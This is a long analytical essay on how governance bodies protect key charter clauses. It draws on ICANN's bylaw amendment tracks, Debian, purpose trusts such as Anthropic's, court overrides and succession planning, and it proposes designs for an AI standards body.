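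3. The amendment takes effect only if at least three support it and no more than one objects.

With 16 directors, a standard amendment needs a two-thirds majority, or 11 votes. A three-quarters majority requires 12. The higher threshold adds one vote and reduces the number of directors needed to block an amendment from six to five.

Amending a standard ICANN bylaw takes two thirds "of all Directors", and that phrase makes a bigger difference than the fraction. Under Section 2.1 of ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2022), a board vote normally counts only the directors at the meeting, but "of all Directors" includes absent ones too. Nine directors make a quorum, so if two thirds of those present were enough, six could amend a standard bylaw. The actual rule requires 11 votes, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against.

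### What silence does

ICANN's two amendment tracks differ most when the community does nothing. ICANN treats a group that misses the deadline as abstaining. Abstentions make a standard amendment more likely to pass, because blocking it takes three groups, and a fundamental amendment less likely to pass, because approving it takes three.

The table shows the result for several combinations of views. The standard-track results assume that any opponents have got their petition to a final vote.

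| Groups for the amendment | Groups against | Silent | Standard bylaw | Fundamental bylaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | Takes effect | Fails |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | Takes effect | Fails |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | Takes effect | Takes effect |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | Takes effect | Fails |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | Takes effect | Fails |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | Void | Fails |

Two of the five groups can block a fundamental amendment by objecting to it. For a standard amendment, two objections instead block its rejection, so it can take effect even if the other three groups want to reject it.

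Each group has three choices, which makes 243 possible combinations. Only 41 of them pass a fundamental amendment, and only 41 block a standard one. The combinations are not equally likely, but the counts show how strongly the rules favour rejecting fundamental amendments and passing standard ones.

Some bylaw changes have gone through because nobody objected in time. In 2023 ICANN's board changed standard bylaws, including the rules for its nominating committee. Empowered Community Administration's *Rejection Process Termination Notice* (2023) records that nobody had submitted a petition by the 7 October deadline, which ended the community's part in the process. The people who said nothing may have approved of the change, or they may not have read it.

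### The amendments of 2026

On 3 May 2026 the board approved two fundamental amendments and one standard amendment, so both tracks ran side by side.

| Date in 2026 | Fundamental amendments | Standard amendment |
|---|---|---|
| 11 February | Drafts open for public comment | Draft opens for public comment |
| 3 May | Board approves | Board approves |
| 11 May | ICANN notifies the five groups | ICANN notifies the five groups |
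| 1 June | | At-Large committee petitions for rejection |
| 9 June | | Deadline passes without a second supporter |
| 11 June | Public forum | |
| 3 July | Community certifies its approval | |

The fundamental amendments dealt with oversight of the IANA naming service. Copeland (2026) explained them to managers of national domains in *Fundamental Bylaws Amendments to Articles 17 (Customer Standing Committee) and 18*. The committee that monitors the service could have alternate members, and its effectiveness would be reviewed every five years instead of every three. The naming service has a separate five-year review, and the five years would be counted from when the last review team reported rather than when it first met.

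According to the Empowered Community Administration's *Empowered Community Approval Notice* (2026), four of the five groups approved the change. The governments abstained, according to BTW Media's *The Empowered Community that is not a member*. Their abstention did not block the change because the other four groups had all voted yes. Certification came 61 days after the board's vote and nearly five months after the first public draft.

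The standard amendment was more contentious. ICANN's bylaws require periodic Specific Reviews, in which the community examines matters such as ICANN's accountability and security. Several of these reviews were overdue. The amendment allowed ICANN to pause them for 12 months, which could be extended once to 24, while the community discussed a better system. The board wanted to deal with overlapping reviews, the community's workload and slow progress on earlier recommendations, according to CADE's *ICANN Board approves funding changes and review reform measures*.

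The At-Large committee (ALAC) objected that the board was changing an obligation after failing to meet it. ALAC's *Rejection Action Petition Notice* (2026) calculated that, with a full-length pause, the next accountability review might not report until September 2029, more than nine years after the last one. The committee's chair, Zuck (2026), asked the other groups for support in *ALAC's Rejection Action Permission* and suggested that "remaining in breach is better than sidestepping the bylaws in this way."

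None of them agreed to help, though some shared the committee's worries. In messages forwarded in Chew's *GNSO Council has not supported the ALAC Rejection Action Petition* (2026), the constituency for intellectual property owners supported the concerns in principle but preferred a pause with a time limit to an open-ended breach. It also feared that rejection might delay the reviews further. The council for generic names then declined to join the petition. The address organisation also declined after consulting its regional communities and receiving no support for the petition, as ASO's *Follow up notice to the RIR community* (2026) explains. The petition therefore failed on 9 June without a forum or a final vote.

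The dispute shows that a rule's protection depends on whether it is on the fundamental list. A committee's attendance rules are on the list because they belong to the IANA provisions, but the duty to hold the Specific Reviews is not. If it had been, the board would have needed 12 votes and the active support of three groups to suspend the reviews. The board might have got that support, since the intellectual property owners at least saw merit in the pause. But the address organisation declined because nobody had written in to support the petition. The same lack of interest in a fundamental change could have led it to abstain, which would have counted against the board.

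An AI standards body could make the same mistake by entrenching its mission statement while leaving its rules on independent audits easy to amend. A board under pressure from funders would have little reason to change the mission if it could postpone the audits.

### A veto that nobody has used

According to ICANN's *Bylaws Playbook*, the community did not vote down any amendment of either kind between 2016, when the process began, and October 2025. Of the three 2026 amendments, the community approved two and never voted on the third.

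One explanation is that the veto deters bad proposals. In 2024 ICANN consulted on an amendment that would have set out when community groups could exempt matters from its accountability procedures. The proposal had little support, and ICANN dropped it before the five groups could vote. A narrower amendment exempted decisions on individual grants from two of those procedures, and the community certified its approval in January 2025 (Empowered Community Administration, *Empowered Community Approval Notice*, 2025). A board that expects to need three groups' support has good reason to drop the broad version and keep the narrow one.

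The other explanation is that nobody has tested the veto. Many amendments since 2016 began as requests from the community, so approval was likely from the start. The board might also have dropped the 2024 proposal after a hostile consultation even if the community had no veto. The best evidence of deterrence would be minutes or correspondence showing that directors gave up an amendment they wanted because they expected the groups to refuse it.

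The evidence about the right to reject standard amendments is better, but less encouraging. The At-Large committee had already failed in 2025 with a different kind of petition, which asked for a decision to delay a review to be reconsidered. No other group supported it, and the country-code group objected (Murphy (2025), in *ICANN to review reviews after review review request fails*). In both years the committee had a specific complaint about a missed obligation but could not find one ally. The other groups may have had good reason to refuse, but a group that wants to use the right to reject amendments must persuade bodies with different priorities to act within days.

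BTW Media argues that the system suits an extreme and obvious departure by the board better than everyday grievances. The record is consistent with the point about everyday grievances, but the point about extreme departures remains a prediction. The fundamental track is the better model for a standards body worried about its funders, because the board has to win support for amendments rather than leaving opponents to organise against them.

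### Debian's three-to-one rule

The constitution of Debian, a free operating system developed by volunteers, protects two foundation documents by requiring a supermajority of members to replace them. No second body has to confirm the result. The Social Contract contains the project's promises to users, and the Debian Free Software Guidelines define which software counts as free. To replace either document, members who prefer the change to the default option of doing nothing must outnumber those who prefer the default by at least three to one.

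Debian's developers adopted this rule in 2003, after finding that the constitution was unclear on whether a simple majority could rewrite the Social Contract. The list of foundation documents is in the constitution, which also takes a three-to-one majority to change. Debian therefore blocks the two-step route in the same way as ICANN.

Debian's three-to-one majority is the same fraction as ICANN's three quarters, but Debian counts only people who express a preference. If 225 of 1,000 developers vote for a change and 75 vote against, it can pass with the support of less than a quarter of all developers. If Debian counted all developers, as ICANN counts all its directors, the change would need 750 votes. Debian also requires a minimum number of votes in favour, based on the square root of the number of developers, but for 1,000 developers it is only 48.

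Counting only the votes cast suits a large group of volunteers, many of whom ignore most ballots, but it gives an organised minority more influence when turnout is low. If 300 people vote, 76 can block a change. Debian's sponsors have no votes, but a company that employed 76 active developers could block an amendment at that turnout if they all voted its way.

Debian's supermajority rule has faced a harder test than ICANN's veto. In 2022 the developers disagreed about whether official installers should include non-free firmware, the proprietary code that much modern hardware needs to work. Several options were on the ballot, and the winner changed the Social Contract to allow it. The project was able to settle this divisive question despite the supermajority rule because enough of the opponents' usual allies had come to accept that many computers would not work properly without the firmware.

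### Golden shares and purpose trusts

ICANN's second body consists of its own participants, and Debian's voters are its own developers. If funders came to dominate either electorate, a high threshold for amendments would eventually stop protecting anyone. A charter can guard against this by giving an outside party a veto over amendments.

In a company, the usual tool is a golden share, which carries a veto over listed decisions and little or no claim on profits. The British government kept golden shares in several companies it privatised in the 1980s. A company's articles might, for example, cap any one shareholder's stake and require the government's consent to change the cap, even if every ordinary shareholder voted for the change. Private owners have copied the idea. In 2018 the owners of Ecosia, a German search engine, gave a veto share to the Purpose Foundation so that they could no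 longer sell the company or take out its profits.

Most standards bodies are non-profits without shares, but they can get a similar effect from a bylaw that requires a named organisation's written consent to amend certain clauses. That bylaw must be one of the protected clauses too, or the board can delete it and then amend the others.

The consent holder can be a purpose trust, which exists to pursue a stated aim rather than to benefit particular people. Its trustees must follow that aim when deciding whether to consent. In 2022, the clothing company Patagonia set up the Patagonia Purpose Trust, which holds all the voting shares and must approve changes to the company's charter. A separate non-profit owns the non-voting shares. The founder's family guides the trust, so the arrangement protects the company's purpose from outside buyers more than from the family.

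Anthropic, one of the companies planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, has its own purpose trust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect some of the company's directors. In 2023, Anthropic said a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, which it saw as a safeguard in case the experimental trust proved flawed. A similar override in a standards body would matter most if the funders held the votes, because they could then agree among themselves to remove the consent holder.

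The trustees also need an income that the funders do not control, and a way to choose replacements without the board's involvement. Otherwise a board that wants an amendment can wait for the trust to run short of money or for a vacancy. The charter should also specify what happens if the trustees do not reply. If they have 60 days to answer and silence counts as consent, an understaffed trust could approve an amendment by missing the deadline. If silence counts as refusal, the board cannot change the protected clauses until someone gets the trust working again.

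## Ways round entrenched clauses and the cost of rigidity

A board that lacks the votes to amend an entrenched clause can often get around it by reading it narrowly, ceasing to apply it, or moving the body's work to an organisation the clause does not cover. Drafters can block most of these routes with more rules, but each extra rule makes the founders' mistakes in the charter harder to correct.

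### Changing the effect of a clause but not its wording

On the hypothetical nine-member board described earlier, five directors want to delete the charter's limit on AI companies' employees, but they need seven votes.

The five could start by reinterpreting the clause, deciding by ordinary vote that a consultant who earns all her income from one AI developer is not its "employee". To prevent this, the charter can put the definition inside the protected clause and send disputes about its meaning to an outside panel. At ICANN, for example, independent panels can rule on whether the board has broken the bylaws. But no definition covers every arrangement, and a panel can act only when someone brings it a case.

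The five could also withhold money or staff from the office that applies the clause. If a conflicts officer checks who employs each committee member, the board can leave the post vacant or cut its budget. The United States similarly blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes. By December 2019 it had too few members to hear a new case, although the treaty still gave countries a right to appeal. A charter can guard against this by setting a minimum budget, keeping an officer in post until a successor arrives, and letting an outsider fill any long vacancy. But a minimum budget in dollars loses value with inflation, and even a well-funded officer depends on the board for records.

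A board can also get round an entrenched limit by founding a new organisation without it, licensing the standards to that organisation and encouraging the staff to follow. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015. It set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and most of its staff and research ended up there. The non-profit kept control of the subsidiary, whose agreement bound it to the non-profit's mission. A board that wanted to escape its charter could leave out both protections.

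A charter can treat a large transfer of assets as an amendment, as ICANN does with a sale of all or nearly all its assets. A board could still try to sell the body in pieces, each too small to trigger the rule. A standards body's most important assets are the copyright in its texts, its name and its register of certified companies, and these may look small in its accounts. The charter can list them and add up transfers over several years, but it cannot stop engineers from resigning and joining the new organisation.

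A merger can replace the old charter with that of the surviving organisation, and dissolution ends every clause. The charter can require the same votes and consents for either step as for changing its best-protected clause, but if the body cannot pay its debts, a court may close it without any of those consents.

A body inside a larger organisation is also vulnerable because its parent may be able to overrule it. The Agentic AI Foundation, for instance, is a fund within the Linux Foundation. Such a fund can ask its parent to give up certain powers by contract, but the two can later agree to change the contract. Separate incorporation gives better protection but requires separate accounts, insurance and staff.

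### The reviews that ICANN did not hold

A board can also leave a rule in place and not follow it. ICANN did this with its Specific Reviews before it suspended them in 2026. The reviews of accountability, security and domain registration data are due every five years, and the next accountability review should have started in 2023. According to ICANN's *Approved Resolutions* (2025), the board deferred it in April 2024 for "a limited time not to exceed twelve months", then deferred it again in May 2025. The other two reviews were also delayed, because an earlier review team wanted the accountability review to consider the future of those two first.

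The board did all this by resolution before it proposed any amendment. ICANN's *Standard Bylaws Amendment*, the consultation page for the 2026 proposal, acknowledged that ICANN was "not in compliance with its obligations under the Bylaws". The proposal kept the wording of the duty but added a temporary article suspending that duty.

Five groups and eight individuals commented. Most supported the pause, according to ICANN's *Public Comment Summary Report* (2026), and nobody called the 24-month maximum too long. The group for non-commercial users accepted the pause only as a limited measure and asked the board not to suspend reviews routinely. ICANN's staff responded by planning to add regular progress reports and a published reason for any extension. ALAC, the At-Large committee, still objected, pointing out that ICANN had also halted a pilot of a broader review in May 2025, a year after starting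 it.

ALAC's petition failed (Wheeler, 2026, *Expiration of Rejection Action Petition Support Period*), so the suspension went through. It can last until about the middle of 2028. A community working group published a draft of a new review system in June 2026, and in August ICANN (2026) reported that the group was considering 23 comments on it.

Reviews of the IANA naming service, which ICANN's fundamental bylaws protect, fared better. The board proposed adjusting them rather than suspending them, according to CADE's *ICANN opens consultation on bylaw changes affecting oversight of key internet functions*. The comparison suggests that entrenchment helps, though the IANA reviews are also narrower and may have been easier to keep going.

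Entrenchment alone would not have stopped the deferrals of 2024 and 2025, because the board did not amend anything and could have missed a deadline in a fundamental bylaw in the same way. The community's remedy was a petition like the one ALAC tried in 2025, which Murphy reported needed the support of three groups.

A stronger charter could let an outside organisation appoint the reviewers, at the body's expense, if the board has not convened a review by a fixed date. The board could then no longer delay a review by doing nothing, but the reviewers would still need documents, and ICANN's volunteers were already struggling with the number of reviews.

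### Changes that members or a court can still make

Some overrides are lawful whatever the charter provides. Members of a UK company can normally amend its articles by special resolution, which needs 75% of the votes. Section 22 of the *Companies Act 2006* lets companies, including many British non-profits, make chosen provisions harder to amend. But the section still allows a change to an entrenched provision if all the members agree, or if a court or other authority with the necessary power orders it.

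Both of these exceptions are in force, but subsection (2) is not. It would have allowed a company to add an entrenched provision only when the company was formed or with every member's agreement. The government left it out when it brought the rest of the section into force on 1 October 2009. A three-quarters majority in an existing company can therefore apparently entrench a new provision, and a later majority of the same size may be unable to undo it. Funders who briefly controlled a standards body could use this to protect their own seats.

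The unanimity exception makes the choice of members important. If eight AI companies are a body's only members, they can together remove any safeguard. A consumer organisation admitted as a ninth member could block this, provided the other eight cannot expel it. For charities in England and Wales, the Charity Commission must also consent to certain changes, including most changes to a charitable company's purposes.

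A court can change even a non-profit's strictest rules, as one did for the Barnes Foundation in Pennsylvania. Albert Barnes required that his art collection stay exactly where he had arranged it, in a gallery outside Philadelphia. He also restricted how the foundation could invest. By 2002 the foundation was running out of money, partly because of expensive legal disputes. Three philanthropies offered to help raise $150 million if it enlarged its board and moved the collection into the city. A court approved both changes in 2004, and the new gallery opened in 2012.

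The strict rules left the foundation with few ways to earn or save money. This strengthened the funders' position when the foundation needed rescuing, and the rules did not keep funders out of the decision. A charter could reduce this risk by allowing a narrow emergency change, such as a temporary release from investment limits, while the body still has enough money to refuse a funder's offer.

### Who can take a board to court

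A protected clause is of little use if nobody who objects to a breach can enforce it. The right to bring a case, called standing, depends on the law under which the body is organised.

| Who can act | When this works | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Some members are independent of the board and have legal rights | The body has no members, or its funders are the members |
| Directors | A dissenting director will sue colleagues | The majority removes the dissenter, or every director supports the breach |
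| Attorney general or charity regulator | The breach is large and public | The office lacks staff or has other priorities |
| Named third party | The charter or a contract gives it a clear right and the means to use it | It closes, runs out of money or misses a deadline |

Users of a standard and members of the public usually have no standing to sue. When critics of the Barnes Foundation's move tried to reopen the case in 2008, the judge refused because they lacked standing. California partly remedies this by letting its attorney general allow a private person to sue over the misuse of charitable assets.

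Attorneys general can also influence an organisation without going to trial. California's attorney general wrote to ICANN in April 2020 to oppose the sale of the .org registry, about two weeks before ICANN blocked it. In 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware examined OpenAI's plan to restructure, and let it proceed in October after OpenAI made commitments on safety and agreed that its non-profit would keep the power to appoint the for-profit company's directors. Few standards bodies would attract that much attention, particularly over a dispute about who sits on a technical committee.

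A named third party is more likely to notice such a breach, but the law may limit its power. California allows a non-profit's bylaws to require an outsider's written approval for amendments. Unless the bylaws or articles provide otherwise, that requirement lapses if the outsider no longer exists or does not answer a formal notice by the deadline, which can fall about a month after the notice. A drafter who wants silence to count as refusal must therefore say so in the bylaws or articles.

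### Anthropic's trust and those who can overrule it

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes three ways to amend the terms of Anthropic's trust, one of which was the stockholder override. The second required the consent of the trustees and the stockholders. The third required the consent of the trustees and the directors, and was available only until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board.

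The supermajority that stockholders needed for the override was to grow as the company's technology became more powerful. Without the percentages, outsiders could not judge how easily a few large investors might reach it. Anthropic also said that the company, and stockholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough, could enforce the trust agreement, but it did not list the wider public, whose interests the trustees are supposed to weigh.

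The balance of power has since changed. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors, and a company owned by the seven founders holds a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters. The strategic partners that invested in Anthropic mostly hold non-voting stock.

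Outside investors therefore cannot win a general stockholder vote if the founders vote together against them. If a change needed 75% of those votes, the founders would supply 50.1 percentage points and need about half of everyone else's votes. The 2023 override could once have let investors overrule the trustees, but under this structure they would need the founders' help.

It is unclear whether that override survived the listing in its original form. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, examined the certificate of incorporation in early October and found no clause letting stockholders override the trust. Converting the trust's special share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent. loops presumed that the trust agreement, which is not public, contained the override. Later that month, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees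 together could overrule the trust.

*Anthropic上市在即* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report based on TechCrunch's coverage, describes one mechanism. Anthropic's trust chooses four of the seven directors, and the founders can elect the other three. But if the trust fills a particular one of its four seats, or removes that seat's holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to a vote of employees. The trust therefore has sole control of only three seats, the same number as the founders, and employees may decide who fills the seventh.

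Employees may care more about the mission than outside investors do, but many also own stock and work for the founders. A standards body that copied the arrangement would give the tie-breaking vote to people with a stake in the result. It would do better to give any override to a group that neither funds the body nor works for it, and to publish the required majority.

### Can an amendment rule amend itself?

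Double entrenchment uses a charter's amendment rule to protect that same rule. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross argued in *On Self-Reference and a Puzzle in Constitutional Law* (1969) that this involves a contradiction.

Suppose rule A lets seven of nine directors amend the charter and allows no other method. Seven directors use it to adopt rule B, which lets five directors amend the charter and also allows no other method. The argument for B's validity runs as follows:

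1. Under A, the charter contains whatever seven directors adopt.
2. Seven directors adopted B.
3. Therefore B is valid, and five directors, not seven, can amend the charter.

If an amendment rule (A) is used to replace itself with a new rule (B), the conclusion that B is valid contradicts the premise that supports it, which is A. Ross argued that no valid deduction from consistent premises could do that, so an amendment rule could not authorise its own replacement. Pointing out that A applied before the vote and B afterwards does not fully solve the problem, because B still gets its authority from a rule it contradicts.

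Ross knew that countries do replace their amendment rules. He explained this by supposing a deeper, unwritten rule: obey the authority named in the amendment clause until that authority names a successor, then obey the successor, and so on. No one can amend this deeper rule by the ordinary procedure.

Peter Suber, an American philosopher, replied in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990). He agreed that self-amendment is contradictory if legal validity depends on formal deduction, but he rejected that test. He argued that a rule is law because the people and officials who live under it accept it as law, and they have accepted changes to amendment clauses many times. Suber saw no need for an unamendable rule beneath the amendment clause, because law can tolerate a contradiction that would invalidate a proof.

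A drafter can avoid most of the practical doubt by stating that the amendment rule applies to itself. But if acceptance makes a change valid, as Suber argues, a board may get away with an irregular change when nobody with standing objects.

### What national constitutions show

There is far more evidence about amendment rules in countries than in private bodies. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2015), Tom Ginsburg and James Melton tested whether strict rules make change rarer. They modelled how often countries amended their constitutions, using data from the Comparative Constitutions Project. They compared the formal procedure with what they called amendment culture, meaning a country's shared attitudes to changing its constitution. Nobody can observe such attitudes across two centuries, so they measured culture by the rate at which the country had amended its previous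 constitution.

That earlier rate predicted amendment better than the formal rules did, which had little consistent effect. The rules may still matter, because countries that expect frequent disputes may choose stricter ones, which would hide some of the rules' effect. The earlier rate could reflect lasting political conditions, such as one party's dominance, as well as attitudes.

*The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), an earlier study by Zachary Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, covered more than 900 constitutions from 1789 to 2005. It used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, to estimate the risk that a country would replace its constitution in a given year, allowing for shocks such as wars and coups. The study estimated a life expectancy of about 19 years and found that constitutions tended to last longer if they were easier to amend,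 more detailed or drafted with broad participation.

A plausible explanation is that countries eventually replace constitutions they can't amend. But the researchers had to estimate flexibility partly from amendment procedures, and the 2015 results cast doubt on how well procedures measure it. The link between flexibility and survival is therefore less certain than the number of constitutions suggests.

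Standards bodies differ from countries in ways that could shift the results in either direction. A court outside the body can enforce its charter, so formal rules may matter more than they do for a government that controls its own police. Members can also leave much more easily than citizens can, and a rigid body may lose them to a rival before it rewrites its charter. Attitudes may be less stable too, since five new directors can change the habits of a nine-person board within a year. The studies are a good reason to expect people to seek change by other means when a charter is hard to amend, but they don't show whether a drafter should require a two-thirds or a three-quarters majority.

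### Deciding what to protect

The best candidates for entrenchment are clauses that the people in control would gain from changing and that should still make sense in 20 years.

| Clause | What those in control could gain by changing it | How fast it dates | Entrench it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Freedom to serve funders instead of the public | Slowly, if the wording is broad | Yes |
| Appointment and removal rules | Allies in the seats that decide | Slowly | Yes |
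| Separation of funders from decisions | Votes in return for money | Slowly, though definitions need updating | Yes |
| Independent reviews | Less scrutiny | The duty slowly, the timetable faster | The duty, with room to adjust the timetable |
| Amendment rule | An easier route to all the changes above | Slowly | Yes |
| Technical content | Lighter duties for AI companies | Sometimes within months | No |

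Freezing a standard's technical content would do more harm than leaving it open to change, even though companies could gain a lot from weakening it. A test that identifies dangerous models this year may miss them next year, and developers could learn to pass a test that the body could not replace. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, but it lets the European Commission change that threshold without a new act of Parliament. A charter can similarly entrench the rules on who sits on the technical committee while leaving the test to the committee.

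Founders may be wrong about even the stronger candidates for entrenchment. A purpose limited to "frontier models" could exclude the systems that cause the most harm in 2040. Appointment rules might reserve seats for organisations that later lose their expertise or independence. If AI companies write the charter, entrenchment could also preserve the influence it was supposed to limit, because a later board would need a supermajority to remove a privilege that the founders gave themselves by simple majority.

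Founders can make some allowance for their own mistakes. They could let the majority required to change a clause rise over time, as Anthropic planned for its trust, so that early errors are easier to fix. But the clause would then be easiest to change in the first years, when a new body may depend most on its founding funders. Alternatively, the protection could expire after ten years unless an independent group renews it. That would force someone to reconsider the clause, but it would also give anyone hoping to remove it a date to wait for.

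## Planning for the failure of a standards body

A standards body with a well-protected charter will still fail if it runs out of money or has nobody left to run it. Companies may still need its standards after that, particularly any that a law refers to. If the charter does not specify who takes over, a court, a creditor or a government agency will probably decide, and may give little weight to the body's purpose.

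### Four failures and who may declare them

A standards body can lose its income, its working board, or the host or government contract it depends on, or it can fall under the control of the companies it regulates. These failures need different plans. For example, a large reserve helps a body that has lost a funder, but it also lets a body controlled by those companies carry on for longer.

A charter could use triggers like these, with figures to suit the body:

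| Failure | Observable trigger | Who may declare it |
|---|---|---|
| The money stops | Free reserves fall below six months' spending | The auditor, from published monthly accounts |
| Capture | Funders hold more seats than the charter allows for 60 days, or the board skips a required review | An outside panel, at the request of a consent holder or of members who do not fund the body |
| No working board | The board has had too few directors for a quorum for 90 days | The secretary or any remaining director, with an outside arbiter for disputes |
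| The host or contractor withdraws | It gives notice, or a contract has six months left and no renewal | The chief executive, or nobody if the plan starts automatically |

Funders are missing from the last column because a declaration can put the body into new hands.

A good trigger for a failure plan is a fact that opponents would find hard to dispute. ICANN has such a trigger for the companies that run newer internet domains such as .shop. If lookups for a whole domain fail for four hours in a week, ICANN can bring in an emergency operator. It first did so in December 2017, for .wed. The companies must also deposit copies of their data with an escrow agent, an independent party that releases the copies under agreed conditions.

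Capture is the hardest failure to define this way. The triggers in the table apply when a board breaks rules, but not when it obeys every rule and still sides with its funders year after year. An outside panel could judge whether that has happened, but its verdict would be an opinion, which the board could contest.

A full board can also deadlock. One usable sign is that it has not adopted a budget by the start of the financial year. The charter can let the previous year's budget continue until the board adopts a new one. ICANN's bylaws contain principles for caretaker budgets for a similar reason.

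### The plan, step by step

Planning for failure starts with a reserve, because every later step costs money. The reserve has to cover the cost of closing down as well as the months needed to replace a funder. A body that spends $20 million a year might set aside another $3 million for final salaries, servers, lawyers and the transfer of records, and forbid the board to spend it on anything else.

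If the board cannot act, the charter can give a named administrator emergency powers to pay staff, keep services online and call an election. The administrator should not be able to amend the charter, weaken a standard or sell assets. These powers need an end date, and the charter must specify what happens on that date if no new board is ready. For example, an outside organisation could appoint temporary directors whose only task is to hold an election.

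While the administrator keeps the body running, independent reviewers can work out whether it can recover. The charter should specify who chooses them and how long they have. They might recommend a smaller budget or new directors, or conclude that another organisation should take over.

A standards body needs a contract with its chosen successor, because naming the successor in the charter does not oblige it to take over. The successor should confirm every year that it is still willing and able to do so, and it should have to adopt the original body's protected clauses. A second choice is useful in case the first has also failed, which is quite possible if it relies on the same AI companies for money as the original body.

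When a standards body dissolves, an asset lock requires any assets left after it has paid its debts to go to an organisation with the same purpose, not to members or funders. A British community interest company has a lock by law, and its articles can name the recipient. US charities must leave their remaining assets to charitable purposes. But many industry consortia are trade associations, which often have no such duty. In California, a non-profit formed for its members' mutual benefit can usually share what is left among them. Founders who choose that form have to write the lock themselves and entrench it, or the board can get round every other protected clause by dissolving the body.

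A lock can also be too loose. If it allows any recipient that "promotes safe AI", the last board could choose a lobby group that the body's funders run.

### What a successor has to inherit

Whoever takes over needs more than a copy of the standard.

| Asset | What an open licence gives others | What a successor still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Text and its copyright | The right to publish and revise a copy | People who understand it |
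| Name and certification mark | Usually nothing | Ownership, or a licence that starts on failure |
| Domain names | Nothing | Control of the accounts and money for renewals |
| Secret test data | Nothing, unless the body publishes the data and spoils the test | A copy in escrow, with a duty to keep it secret |
| Registry | At most, copies of past entries | Recognition as the place where new entries are made |

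A licence to fork protects a text well because copying it takes nothing from anyone. Two groups can revise the same AI testing standard in different ways, and users can choose between them. But if both groups award the same safety mark after different tests, buyers can no longer tell what the mark means. Trademark law lets the mark's owner prevent this, so a licence to copy the text rarely includes the mark. If the standards body fails, a liquidator could sell the mark to the highest bidder, perhaps a company that wants it on its own products.

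A registry is valuable because everyone uses the same one. The developers who forked RubyGems could copy its packages, but the standard tools kept using the old server. A rival register of certified AI models would have the same problem if regulators and customers continued to check the original.

The charter can transfer a mark or registry automatically when the body becomes insolvent, but bankruptcy law in the United States and some other countries restricts such clauses. It is safer to put these assets in a separate trust from the start and license them to the body while it works properly.

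### ICANN's separation process

ICANN has an unusually detailed plan for replacing the operator of one function. Its affiliate Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) maintains the internet's root names, the central records of top-level domains such as .org and .de, under a contract with ICANN. If PTI performs badly, the process runs as follows:

1. A committee of PTI's customers tries to fix the problem, and a separate complaints procedure also has to fail.
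2. The councils for country-code and generic domains can then order a special review, each by a supermajority. A regular review can also start the next step.
3. If the reviewers think separation is necessary, they recommend a working group. Both councils must approve it by a supermajority. After public comment the board votes, and the Empowered Community can still reject the board's approval.
4. The working group decides how to solve the problem. It can ask for bids to run the service, which PTI may enter, or recommend that ICANN sell or reorganise PTI.
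5. The group's recommendation goes through both councils, public comment, the board and the community again before ICANN can carry it out.

ICANN's bylaws make it difficult for the board to quietly block a step that the councils have approved. The board needs a two-thirds vote to refuse it. If the board refuses, or does nothing for 45 days, a 21-day period for a public forum follows. The board then has another 45 days to decide, and it can still refuse. If the board let every deadline run out at both stages, these periods would add 222 days, not counting the reviews and the bidding.

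ICANN had a trigger, reviewers and a way to choose a successor in place before any failure. It has never separated the IANA naming function, so the gaps in the plan have not yet forced anyone to improvise or caused any harm. Amendments in 2026 left the reviewers' powers unchanged, according to CADE's *ASO supports ICANN bylaw changes on IANA naming function reviews* (2026).

The separation process suits a slow decline better than a collapse, since ICANN would still have to find a new operator. It also covers only PTI's failure, not ICANN's. A captured ICANN board could refuse a separation, and the community would then have to remove directors or go to court. An AI standards body could still copy the basic structure by putting its register of certified models in an affiliate, under a contract that the body can move to another operator.

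### The KDE Free Qt Foundation

KDE, a community that develops free desktop software, built its programs with a toolkit called Qt. A Norwegian company, Trolltech, owned Qt and offered a free version alongside a paid one. KDE's developers worried that Trolltech or a later owner might withdraw the free version. In 1998, KDE and Trolltech created the KDE Free Qt Foundation to prevent this.

The foundation holds a conditional licence to Qt. Under the current agreement, the owner must publish a free version within 12 months of the paid one. If it fails, the foundation may release Qt under a permissive licence, which would let anyone use the code, even in a closed commercial product. Many of the owner's customers pay to avoid the stricter conditions on the free version, so a permissive release would give them much of what they now pay for.

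KDE and Qt's owner each appoint two of the foundation's four board members, and KDE's side prevails if they disagree, so the owner cannot veto the release. The agreement also survives a takeover or bankruptcy. Qt has passed from Trolltech to Nokia, then to Digia and the Qt Company, and has stayed free throughout. The foundation has never used its power. The threat of a release may have deterred the owners from ending the free version, but they also benefited from the many developers who learned Qt through it.

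The 12-month limit allowed the owner to withhold some work. In April 2020 a KDE representative on the foundation's board reported that the Qt Company was considering restricting all new releases to paying customers for the first year, because it needed income during the pandemic. The company replied that this did not reflect its plans, but in January 2021 it began giving the fixes for an older version, Qt 5.15, to paying customers first. The main consequence of this gap in the agreement was extra work for KDE's developers, who improvised by maintaining their own collection of fixes while they moved their programs to Qt 6.

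If the foundation released the code, it would not get the Qt trademark, the company's engineers or an income to pay for new ones. A similar foundation could hold a licence to an AI standard and publish the text if the standard's owner began to restrict access, but it would need separate rights to any certification mark or secret test.

### AFRINIC

AFRINIC, a non-profit company in Mauritius, is one of five regional internet registries. It allocates internet addresses in Africa and the Indian Ocean region and records who holds them. It had no functioning board for nearly three years, although it had not run out of money. It reported operating costs of $5.1 million for 2025 and reserves of $18.3 million, enough to cover about three and a half years at that rate.

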